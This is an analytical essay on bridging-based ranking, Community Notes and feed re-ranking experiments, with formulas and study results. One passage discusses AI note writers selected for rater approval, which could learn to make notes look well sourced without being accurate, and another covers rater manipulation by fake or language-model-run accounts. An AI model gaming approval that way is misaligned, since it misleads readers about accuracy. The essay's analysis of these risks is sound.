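In surveys about stated preferences or wellbeing, users report on themselves, so the results can miss damage to relations between groups. Two hostile groups could both be happy with feeds that include attacks on their opponents, as the stated-preference timeline of Milli and colleagues still did, while trusting each other less every year. Bridging-based ranking favours items approved by people who usually disagree, so an insult that pleases one side and offends the other gets a low score.

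In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) define a system as bridging to the extent that it increases "mutual understanding and trust across divides" and so makes room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. They apply the idea to people who chair public discussions as well as to software. They treat bridging as a matter of degree, since the same ranker could bridge or polarize depending on how its value model weights bridging signals against engagement.

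Ovadya and Thorburn call approval from both sides of a divide "diverse approval", and treat it as only one signal that a post bridges the divide. People on both sides may like a photo of a puppy without understanding each other any better. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that nobody can directly observe whether a post bridges a divide, so a company that ranks by diverse approval is still optimizing a proxy.

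### Three posts in a divided town

Bridging is easily confused with showing people diverse content, removing toxic content, and ranking by majority vote. Suppose a town has 70 left-leaning users and 30 right-leaning ones, and three posts are candidates for the top of the feed.

| Post | Left-leaning users who approve | Right-leaning users who approve | Total approvals | Lower of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
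| Polite praise for the left's candidate | 63 of 70 (90%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 66 | 10% |
| Polite praise for the right's candidate | 7 of 70 (10%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 34 | 10% |
| A rant, with swearing, about a bank's hidden fees | 42 of 70 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 60 | 60% |

A majority vote ranks the praise for the left's candidate first because the left has more voters. A toxicity filter removes the rant. A rule requiring diverse content shows everyone the praise for both candidates, which could backfire because the research behind Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation found that exposure to opposing views can polarize people. A simple bridging score, which ranks each post by the lower of the two groups' approval rates, puts the rant first.

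### How Community Notes finds agreement

The best-known system that works this way is Community Notes on X, which selects the corrections that appear under posts but does not order the feed. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful. The program began in the United States in January 2021 as Birdwatch, and the team behind it described the method in *Birdwatch* (2022).

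The software first turns the ratings into numbers: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It drops notes with fewer than five ratings and contributors who have rated fewer than ten notes. It then fits one formula to all the remaining ratings, which Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set out as follows:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

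The overall mean reflects how favourably people rate notes in general. The rater term is high for lenient raters. The two viewpoints are positions on a single scale that runs through zero. The product of these positions raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note term covers the approval that neither leniency nor shared viewpoint explains.

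The software estimates raters' viewpoints from their ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. It finds the values of all the terms that bring the predictions closest to the actual ratings, so people who keep rating the same notes the same way end up with similar estimated viewpoints.

Take two notes, and suppose that the overall mean and the rater terms are zero, right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1 and left-leaning raters have −1. Nine right-leaning raters approve note 1, and one left-leaning rater rejects it. Note 2 gets an average of 0.8 from each side. The formula fits each side's average exactly if:

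- for note 1, note term + note viewpoint = 1 and note term − note viewpoint = 0, so both are 0.5
- for note 2, note term + note viewpoint = 0.8 and note term − note viewpoint = 0.8, so the note term is 0.8 and the viewpoint is 0

Note 1 has a higher average rating than note 2, 0.9 to 0.8, but a lower note term, 0.5 to 0.8. Its nine approvals count for no more than its one rejection because the fitted model attributes the difference between the two sides' ratings to viewpoint.

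A note qualifies if its note term is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5. The overall mean isn't zero in practice. With a mean of 0.2, the note terms would be 0.3 and 0.6, so only note 2 would qualify.

The fit also includes penalties that pull every term towards zero unless the ratings justify a larger value. Suppose the software minimizes the squared prediction errors plus twice the square of the note term. With an overall mean of 0.2, note 2 would then have a note term of 0.6 × n/(n + 2) after n ratings split evenly between the sides. The term would be 0.3 after two ratings and 0.5 after ten, so a couple of early favorable ratings aren't enough to get a note published. On X, a note effectively needs ten ratings to appear.

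Further steps make the result more stable. The software removes raters whose ratings keep disagreeing with the final verdicts. According to X's documentation from March 2025, a note that qualifies must wait at least 30 minutes while more ratings arrive. If a separate model predicts that the note will lose its status, the wait can last up to three hours.

X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check the results. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, refitted the formula to 133 million ratings. When they compared a note that X had shown with one that it hadn't, the shown note had the higher note term 92% of the time. The viewpoint scale closely matched American party politics, although it was fitted only to ratings. On that scale, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members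 of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

### What the notes achieve

The team that built Community Notes tested mock-ups on the topics most likely to divide people, including Covid, Donald Trump and Nancy Pelosi. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Keith Coleman, who leads the program, recalls that people across the political spectrum appreciated specific corrections, even when they applied to people they liked. Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues later found that people trusted notes written for a particular post more than generic misinformation flags.

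Notes also reduce sharing. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the team that runs the program, cites two estimates. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author deleted the post. Truong and colleagues, who have no stake in the program, report that researchers agree less about this effect, especially for the early spread of a post and for posts by influential users.

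The early spread matters because notes arrive late. Half of the notes that X showed between January and March 2025 qualified more than 15 hours after the post went up. If a post had already collected 80% of its reposts by then, a 46% cut in the rest would prevent only about 9% of the total. In July 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, said that the platform will send users direct messages about posts that receive a note, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*. The messages could reach people who saw the post before the note appeared.

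Most notes are never shown. By March 2025, 1.15 million contributors had written 1.88 million notes and rated them 135 million times. Of the notes arguing that a post was misleading, X showed 12.0% and rejected 2.8%, while the other 85.2% remained undecided. Truong and colleagues report that the share of all notes shown fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. They also report that 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024.

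X labels undecided notes "Needs More Ratings", which is accurate for only some of them. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of these notes have fewer than ten ratings. The other 46% have enough ratings to qualify but lack agreement across viewpoints, which more ratings may never produce.

Disagreement of that kind is common in politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes written in the same weeks.

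| Election | Share of election notes shown | Share of all notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The share of notes shown was 39% for those about scams and impersonation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system moderates polarizing content too little by design. Partisans may also write worse notes during elections, and a lower share shown could reflect either good notes that one side blocked or bad notes that deserved to fail. But the gap appears in all four countries, and a rule that requires agreement would produce it even if the notes were equally good.

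### Other platforms and AI writers

Meta began its own Community Notes in March 2025 and ended its partnerships with professional fact-checkers in the United States. By July its 70,000 contributors had written about 15,000 notes, and Meta had published about 6% of them. Meta's *Community Notes* explains that its system looks for agreement among people who normally disagree, and identifies them only by their past ratings. TikTok's version, Footnotes, had more than 80,000 contributors that July, and YouTube has adopted a similar approach. Truong and colleagues could study only X's algorithm because Meta and TikTok don't give researchers access to theirs.

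In September 2025 X began to let outside programs propose Community Notes. An AI writer must pass quality checks on its 50 most recent notes before people can rate its work, and its daily quota then depends on its results. It may submit 50 notes a day if helpful verdicts exceed unhelpful ones by 10% of its notes, and 500 a day if the margin is 20%. People still do all the rating. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that by March 2026 these programs had written 7.4% of notes since the start. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes, compared with 8.9% of those by people, and each published AI note used 304 ratings, compared with 908 for a human one.

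By June a single program, the Community Writer, was writing 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X showed. X runs the program, and DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing*, a newsletter from Indicator, that outsiders learned this only when the team published its paper and code. In September, X's six accounts wrote 55% of all notes rated helpful. DiResta argues that X has thereby taken back much of the power it had given to users. Miller and colleagues stressed in their paper that the program uses only the public interface, obeys the same quotas as any other AI writer and can't publish anything that human raters don't approve. DiResta accepts the point about raters, but notes that an outsider would have to pay for the AI model and data that X's engineers use for free.

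The Community Writer looks for posts likely to earn a helpful note and has two versions of X's chatbot, Grok, research and draft notes. One version had extra training on what people had previously found helpful. Other models then discard drafts that raters would probably reject. After submission, another model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. In June the program drafted about 240,000 notes, submitted about 40,000 and got about 3,600 published.

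This saves volunteers a lot of work, but it also means that notes are now optimized for the approval score. Five out of six drafts are discarded before anyone rates them, mostly because a model predicted that raters would not like them. The program does check sources, with one model comparing screenshots of the cited pages with the images and video in the post, and a false note that pleases both sides is harder to write than one that pleases a single side. But an AI writer selected for approval could learn to make its notes look well sourced in cases where raters seldom follow the links. R Street Institute treats the AI notes' higher success rate as a sign of quality, but these programs are designed to win raters' approval, so an independent check of accuracy would be better evidence. The check that Miller and colleagues cite found 97% of notes on Covid vaccines entirely accurate, but it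 dates from 2024, before the first AI writer.

Even with AI writers, the main bottleneck is still getting notes rated. X now shows 86% more notes a day than it did before AI writers were introduced, but according to DiResta, 88% of notes were still waiting for ratings in October 2026.

### Scoring the text instead of the approvals

A ranker can also use a post's content as a signal of bridging. Ovadya and Thorburn list content as a source of signals alongside surveys and patterns of approval. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has built text classifiers that score comments for qualities such as curiosity, compassion and respect. A company can give these scores a weight in its value model, as it would a predicted survey answer.

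Classifiers for qualities such as curiosity and compassion can score a new post before anyone has reacted to it, without any record of anyone's politics. Approval across groups takes time to collect, and most posts never get enough of it, as Community Notes shows. The two methods can also disagree. "I may be wrong, and I'd love to hear other views, but did anyone ever test these vaccines?" should score well for curiosity, but it implies something false and would annoy many of the people whose views it invites. "Polling stations close at eight, not ten" shows no curiosity or compassion, yet voters of every party would find it useful.

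A classifier measures whether a post resembles writing that the classifier's developers consider bridging. Creators can imitate this style by adding a humble opening sentence, and a language model could do this for every post at almost no cost. To raise their cross-group approval, creators would have to win over people on the other side or create accounts that pass for them.

CNetS, a research centre at Indiana University, entered a ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge that scores the emotional responses a post draws, penalizes harmful reactions and estimates how wide a range of political views the engaged users hold. According to CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), X was testing a way to use approval alone to spotlight posts popular among users who normally disagree. Researchers have since tried several bridging rankers, which favour such posts, on live feeds.

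### Raters who cheat

Requiring approval from both sides stops one side from approving a note on its own, but it gives a lot of power to anyone who can pass as the other side. Nine right-leaning raters approved note 1 and one left-leaning rater rejected it. If its supporters add two accounts that have spent months rating like left-leaning users, and both approve the note, the plain average rises only from 0.90 to 0.92. But the left's average rises from 0 to 0.67, which raises the note term from 0.50 to 0.83 and puts note 1 ahead of note 2.

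Truong and colleagues tested the opposite attack, in which raters try to suppress good notes. They ran X's published code on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were truly helpful. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the software left only 1.3% of the helpful ones unpublished. In a more realistic simulation, 10,750 raters rated fewer than 1% of the possible rater-note pairs. The software then left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished in every condition, although all the raters were honest.

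They then added raters who marked down any note they could see was helpful. When about 12% of all raters did this consistently, every note the software published was unhelpful. The software removes unreliable raters by comparing each person's ratings with the final verdicts. This worked while the bad raters were few, but above about 12% they influenced the verdicts so much, even without coordinating, that they no longer stood out. Truong and colleagues conclude that 5 to 20% of raters can also suppress notes of a chosen leaning.

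Twelve percent of X's contributors would be well over 100,000 accounts, but an attacker needs a large share only of the people who rate the targeted notes. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes what may be the first documented political case. During the 2024 British election, five accounts voted down 97% of the corrective notes on posts they wanted to protect. They also wrote their own notes, sometimes in identical words, arguing that no correction was needed. Notes disappeared at a higher rate than usual from 84 posts by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other Conservative accounts. Indicator couldn't establish who ran the accounts, and some of their objections were right. Other cases are less clear. The security company ActiveFence, which sells protection against such campaigns, reports in *Hijacking Community Notes* that 156 of 2,018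 posts promoting a Russian propaganda network had notes, and that some of these notes supported the propaganda.

X has several defences against manipulation. Contributors need an account at least six months old and a verified phone number, and they must rate other people's notes before writing their own. The software gives more weight to people with a good record of identifying notes that different sides find helpful. Community Notes' *Contributor Scores* says this is partly meant to make manipulation harder. Since March 2025, the model that can delay a note has also taken account of sudden bursts of ratings, a likely sign of coordination.

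These measures make an attack take more time and work. An account that wants to pass as left-leaning has to rate many notes as a left-leaning person would, and most of those ratings help the side it opposes. But language models could do the rating, since they already kept accounts acting in line with a political leaning for the audit by Morosini and colleagues. An attacker could have such accounts rate notes honestly for six months and then cheat in the week of an election.

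### Disagreements off the main axis

Community Notes places all raters on a single viewpoint scale. Its designers tested it in the United States, where one left–right line describes most political conflict fairly well. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked whether it works elsewhere. They estimated the politics of X users in 13 countries from the members of parliament those users followed, and compared the estimates with the viewpoints inferred from ratings. In every country the scale captured the main political divide, even when they accounted for a second dimension, trust in elites and institutions.

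This answers the worry that the scale picks up something irrelevant in countries such as Japan or Brazil, but it leaves open what happens to people whose disagreement with the majority doesn't follow the main divide. Suppose 50 people on the left and 50 on the right rate a note that misdescribes a religious minority. Five people on each side belong to the minority and reject the note, and everyone else approves it. Both sides average 0.9, so the note has a viewpoint of zero and appears to have broad agreement, even though the ten people who know most about the subject rejected it.

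More dimensions would help only if the minority rated enough notes for the software to detect its common pattern. A smaller group's ratings improve the overall fit less, so the penalties make the software less likely to find a separate viewpoint for it.

### Agreement, truth and conflicts worth having

Agreement between opposing groups is evidence of truth when each side would notice the other's mistakes. It is weaker evidence when both sides share a mistake, or when the facts favour one side and the other won't admit it. Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of the misleading posts on X that had accurate notes never displayed them.

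The sources that notes cite can bring outside evidence into the process. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* that notes and professional fact-checking complement each other. They found that notes about already documented falsehoods were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. But across all proposed notes, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 3.5% linked to professional fact-checks. Meta's decision to stop paying American fact-checkers may therefore weaken the notes meant to replace them, at least for falsehoods that professionals have already investigated.

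In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes building her own AI writer to correct rumours before the American elections of November 2026. She has supported Community Notes since 2022, because people who dismiss official corrections may accept one from other users, but she writes that consensus has its limits. If one party's supporters believe that officials rig elections, they may reject every note that contradicts this, however well sourced. A rule that requires their approval then leaves the false claim uncorrected. X could publish such notes based on their sources, but someone at X would have to judge those sources, and the program was created to avoid that kind of judgement.

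Bridging could also bury arguments that ought to divide people. Early campaigns against slavery or for women's votes would have scored terribly on cross-group approval, because a high score would have required approval from the people they accused. Ovadya and Thorburn anticipate this objection. They adopt Jonathan Stray's aim of making conflict better, rather than eliminating it or making everyone believe the same things. Under that aim, opponents should be able to fight over slavery or the vote without coming to see each other as less than human.

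That answers the objection to the goal, but not the objection to the proxy. Diverse approval gives the same low score to a cruel attack on the other side and to a fair accusation that the other side resents. The harm depends on how a platform uses the score. Community Notes requires diverse approval before showing a note, so a note that one side rejects never appears. A feed can combine the score with other factors, so a divisive post that many people want to read would rank somewhat lower but still appear. Classifiers might give a fair accusation a higher score, since a writer can make one with curiosity and respect, but they would also give a lower score to a victim who is too angry to be polite.

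## Experiments that re-ranked feeds

Community Notes has been in use for years, but it only attaches corrections to posts. To learn whether reordering posts would help people, researchers have to reorder the feeds of randomly chosen users and leave other users' feeds unchanged. Some have done this with a platform's cooperation and some without, and the choice limits what they can learn.

### With and without the platform

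Academics working with Meta changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 American election. A company can change feeds on phones as well as computers, recruit people at the top of their feeds, and record what they see and do there, but it decides which changes researchers may test.

Other researchers re-rank feeds without the company's cooperation by asking participants to install a browser extension. When a participant opens X, the extension intercepts the posts that X sends to the browser and forwards their text to the researchers' server, where a classifier or a language model scores the posts. The server then sends back a new order for the browser to display. The control group's posts go through the same process but come back in their original order, so both groups wait equally long.

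Extensions of this kind work only on computers, while most people read social media on their phones. They also change only the participants' feeds, so the participants' friends go on sharing what they always did. Creators don't adapt either, since a politician who writes for X has no reason to change her posts just because a few thousand people see them in a different order. An extension can therefore measure the effect of how a ranker selects posts, but not how writers respond to the score, as BuzzFeed and the Polish parties did after 2018.

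### Switching the ranker off and on

The experiments with Meta replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, cut back reshares, removed political ads, or showed people less from sources that shared their politics. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, reports the experiment on like-minded sources, which had a sample of 23,377 Facebook users. The changed feeds ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and the researchers measured attitudes after the election while the changes were still in place. None of the experiments had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes. The chronological feed changed the political content people saw, and people who had it used the platforms less.

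A ranking algorithm could still have affected people's politics before the experiment began. Gauthier and colleagues tested this on X, which in 2023 let users choose between a chronological feed and the default algorithmic one. At the start, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one. The researchers paid each person to use one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

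Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased people's engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, people who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on political opinions.

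Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed showed more conservative content and fewer posts from traditional news media. At the end, 11.7% of the people who moved to it followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People keep following these accounts after the algorithm is turned off, so the accounts' posts then appear in their chronological feed. The chronological-feed experiment at Meta only switched the ranker off, so it could have missed this kind of effect.

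The evidence on the effect of switching the ranker on comes from about 1,200 people who had earlier opted out of X's default feed, and they may respond differently from other users. People's opinions about policy moved, but neither switching the ranker on nor switching it off changed affective polarization, which is how people felt about the two parties.

### Moving hostile posts

The experiments with Meta changed what people read about their opponents only indirectly, because chronological feeds and posts from the other side can also be hostile.

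In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), published in Science, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X and tested the effect of reranking hostile political posts in their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that 10.6% of the posts participants saw before the intervention were hostile by this definition.

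The study lasted ten days. For the first three, nobody's feed changed. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added hostile posts from other participants' feeds for another. Each group had its own control group. At the end, participants rated how warmly they felt towards people in the other party, from 0 to 100.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
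|---|---|---|
| People, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |

The brackets give the 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The two post-study effects are close to the edge of statistical significance, and the true effects could be almost zero or about twice the estimates. Oddly, a 23% increase in hostile posts had about as large an effect as a 91% cut. Perhaps a few extra hostile posts do most of the harm, or perhaps one of the estimates is off by chance.

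Afterwards, 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience on X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects on anger and sadness appeared in the surveys inside the feed but were gone by the final survey.

### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used the same method on a much larger scale. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues held a competition for alternative rankers, and a panel of academics judged the entries. They picked three and added two of their own, which use classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. (Jigsaw paid for part of those two, and some of its staff are co-authors.) Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report the results for all five:

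- **Uprank Bridging** sorted posts and comments by six qualities that Jigsaw's classifiers detect, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** used the same six qualities and subtracted points for insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar features.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradict partisan stereotypes, such as one reporting that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
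- **Diverse Approval** replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

Diverse Approval is the closest of the five to bridging-based ranking, though it relied on predicted approval rather than on votes from real people.

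The second Jigsaw ranker scored each post by taking its average on the six good qualities, then subtracting half its average for manipulative rhetoric and half its average for toxicity. A thoughtful post that includes scaremongering might average 0.6 on the good qualities, 0.6 for manipulative rhetoric and 0.2 for toxicity, giving it a score of 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A plainer post that averaged 0.4 on the good qualities and 0 on the other two measures would score 0.4 and rank above it.

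The extension changed feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. About 17,000 people installed it and the researchers assigned them to groups at random, but many removed it within days. The study's stated sample is the 9,386 people who kept it for at least a week and had completed the first survey. The group sizes in the paper add up to 9,709 because they include 323 people whose extension collected data but who had not completed that survey. Of the stated sample, 53% answered at least one of the two later surveys, which took place just before the November 2024 election and just before the January inauguration. The polarization results are based on these roughly 5,000 people.

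The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, but participants had used the new feeds for less than six months when they answered the final survey. The two Jigsaw rankers started on 6 September. The other three started on X and Reddit in early October and on Facebook on 21 October, less than three months before the final survey.

In the table below, polarization and reported experience are in standard deviations, time is in minutes per day, and an asterisk marks an estimate significant at the 5% level.

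| Ranker | People | Polarization | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | 1,312 | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 1,400 | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | 1,391 | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | +0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | 1,433 | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | −0.30* |
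| Add News | 1,444 | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.03 |
| All five, as published | 6,980 | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.19 |

The polarization index combines the gap in how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other party with the gap in how comfortable they are with friends from each. Taken together, the five rankers reduced the index by 0.027 standard deviations.

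Two of the five rankers, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", individually produced statistically significant reductions in polarization. This doesn't mean the other three failed, because all five estimated effects were in the same direction and were too uncertain for Stray and colleagues to tell the rankers apart. "Uprank Bridging" differs from "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" only in not penalizing toxic posts. The penalty may contribute to the reduction, but chance could easily produce the difference between the two results.

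Diverse Approval had the smallest effect on polarization and reduced time spent the most. This weakens the case for approval across groups as a ranking target, though the researchers never systematically checked whether the language model's predictions matched what Republicans and Democrats actually liked.

Reported experience got slightly worse, as measured by the Neely Center's questions about good and bad experiences on a platform. Most of the decline came from two rankers, Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. Add News did worst on this measure, although it did best on another. Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often unpleasant to read, and that these rankers may have displaced posts people valued from accounts they follow.

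The study found no significant effect on wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. The estimated effect on wellbeing was −0.003, with an interval from about −0.04 to +0.03. An improvement as large as the 0.060 that people gained by leaving Facebook is therefore unlikely, though the questions in the two studies differed. Even Add News, the ranker designed to increase news knowledge, had no measurable effect on it.

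### Feeds made for the experiment

William Brady and colleagues ran their trial on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds, so they did not need a browser extension. They assigned each of 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed them in reverse-chronological order, and a "diversified extremity" feed gave less prominence to the people who post most.

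*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), a paper in Nature, compares engagement, chronological and redesigned feeds. After the election, the engagement feed contained up to 79% more moral outrage and 57% more political content than the chronological one. Compared with readers of the chronological feed, its readers also came to think that people in their network disliked the other party more. The redesigned feed showed less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and its readers judged more accurately what others considered acceptable to post, but it did not significantly reduce animosity.

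It is not entirely clear what the redesign did. In *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026), Brady says his team made no "top-down decision about content" and only reduced the influence of extreme users. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) adds that the ranker made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If so, part of the drop in toxicity shows only that this filtering worked. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the result may not carry over to X or Facebook.

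Only 13.6% of the trial's participants ever engaged with a toxic post, and the most active 5% accounted for three quarters of that engagement. A ranker that treats engagement with such posts as a sign of what users want would be learning from a small minority.

Jason Burton and colleagues went further from real platforms and simulated one. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes their two-stage experiment. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short argumentative posts about six topics. Then 1,000 other people stated their beliefs on those topics, read a three-post feed on them, and stated their beliefs again. The researchers filled the feeds in one of five ways:

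- at random
- with the posts that drew the most engagement of any kind
- with the posts that the reader's own political side approved of
- with the posts that both sides approved of (bridging)
- with the posts expected to make the group's beliefs more accurate ("intelligence" ranking)

Feeds of posts approved by the reader's own side, the condition closest to a personalized engagement feed, left people with the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, yet readers rated these feeds as more insightful. Among these experiments, this is the clearest case of people approving of a feed that misinformed them, and it is a problem for any ranker trained on whether readers found a post worthwhile. Bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer together on some topics, and intelligence ranking made beliefs more accurate than random or engagement ranking did.

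The feed had only three posts, though, and the researchers asked about beliefs soon after people had read them. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports three other experiments, which simulated YouTube-style recommendations on gun policy and the minimum wage. Recommendations slanted towards one side had limited effects on people's attitudes compared with balanced ones.

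### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What changed | Time before the last survey | Feelings about the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* | Fewer posts from sources on the user's own side | Up to three months | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's own ranker, on or off | About seven weeks | No detectable change |
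| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or up | One week | Two points warmer or colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Five rankers that promoted, added or penalized certain kinds of post | Three to four months | Gap between parties 1.5 points smaller |
| Brady and colleagues | Fewer posts from the most prolific accounts | Eight weeks | No significant change |

The experiments that affected people's feelings mostly changed the tone or content of posts, while those with no such effect mostly changed the posts' sources or order. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives this as the most likely reason its results differ from Meta's, since the Meta experiments showed people more posts from the other side but did not select posts that bridge the divide.

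The size of the reduction in hostile posts probably matters too. Removing 91% of the hostile posts from a feed in which they make up 10.6% cuts their share by nearly ten percentage points. In the audit of X by Morosini and colleagues, the share of polarizing posts was only 4.5 points lower in the chronological feed than in the algorithmic one. The comparison is rough because the two studies define a bad post differently, but it suggests that switching to a chronological feed removes less hostility than filtering out hostile posts, which fits the null results for affective polarization.

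A longer experiment could find either smaller or larger effects. Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings during the treatment and just after it, when any effect should be fresh, and their effects on emotion had faded by the final survey. Stray and colleagues measured after months, by which time the novelty had worn off but any slow change would have had time to build up. Nobody has run the same ranker for both a week and six months, so it is unknown how much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from duration.

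The experiments also differ in their outcomes. The finding of "no effect on attitudes" covered more attitudes in the Meta experiments than in the challenge, which found no change in empathy or support for violence but did find one in feelings towards the parties. Gauthier and colleagues found a change in views on policy but none in feelings. Brady's trial changed people's beliefs about what others think, which may or may not lead to a change in their own feelings.

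Some of the disagreement may not be real. By the sample-size formula used earlier for wellbeing, an experiment with 23,377 people can usually detect an effect of about 0.04 standard deviations, or a somewhat smaller one if it also uses people's answers from before the treatment. The challenge's effect was 0.027 standard deviations, so Meta's academic partners could have tested an equally effective ranker and still reported no detectable change.

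### How large the effects are

A shift of 0.027 standard deviations moves a person from the 50th percentile of polarization to about the 51st. On the thermometer, the gap between the parties averaged about 40 points and shrank by 1.5, a change that on its own is significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so their rankers reversed about two and a half years of growth. Piccardi and colleagues make a similar comparison and get about three years. The arithmetic is right, but it sounds impressive mainly because the gap grows slowly, and 1.5 points is less than 4% of the gap.

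Stray and colleagues also describe their 1.5 points as similar to the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the two numbers measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues measured a rise in warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 points are a narrowing of the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other. The gap narrowed because people grew slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. If each change contributed half, warmth towards the other party rose by about 0.7 points, a third of the effect on X. Some readers will not count liking one's own party less as progress.

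The study's researchers preregistered ten primary outcomes, listing them publicly in advance. Testing ten outcomes raises the odds that at least one will appear significant by chance, so a strict correction divides the 5% threshold by ten. The decline in reported experience would still be significant under that correction, but the fall in polarization would not. The fall in polarization is more believable than its significance level alone would make it, because it was consistent across five rankers and agrees with the week-long experiment on X.

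Stray and colleagues expect the effect to be larger if a platform adopted one of these rankers for everyone, for three reasons. The ranker would reach phones, less polarized people would share less polarizing material with their friends, and creators would start writing for the new score. The first two seem likely to help, but creators' behavior is harder to predict. Some would become more constructive, as the researchers hope, while others would learn to get hostile posts past the classifiers. Nobody had a reason to fool the classifiers during the experiment. Creators would have one after a platform-wide launch, so the result could be better or worse than the one measured.

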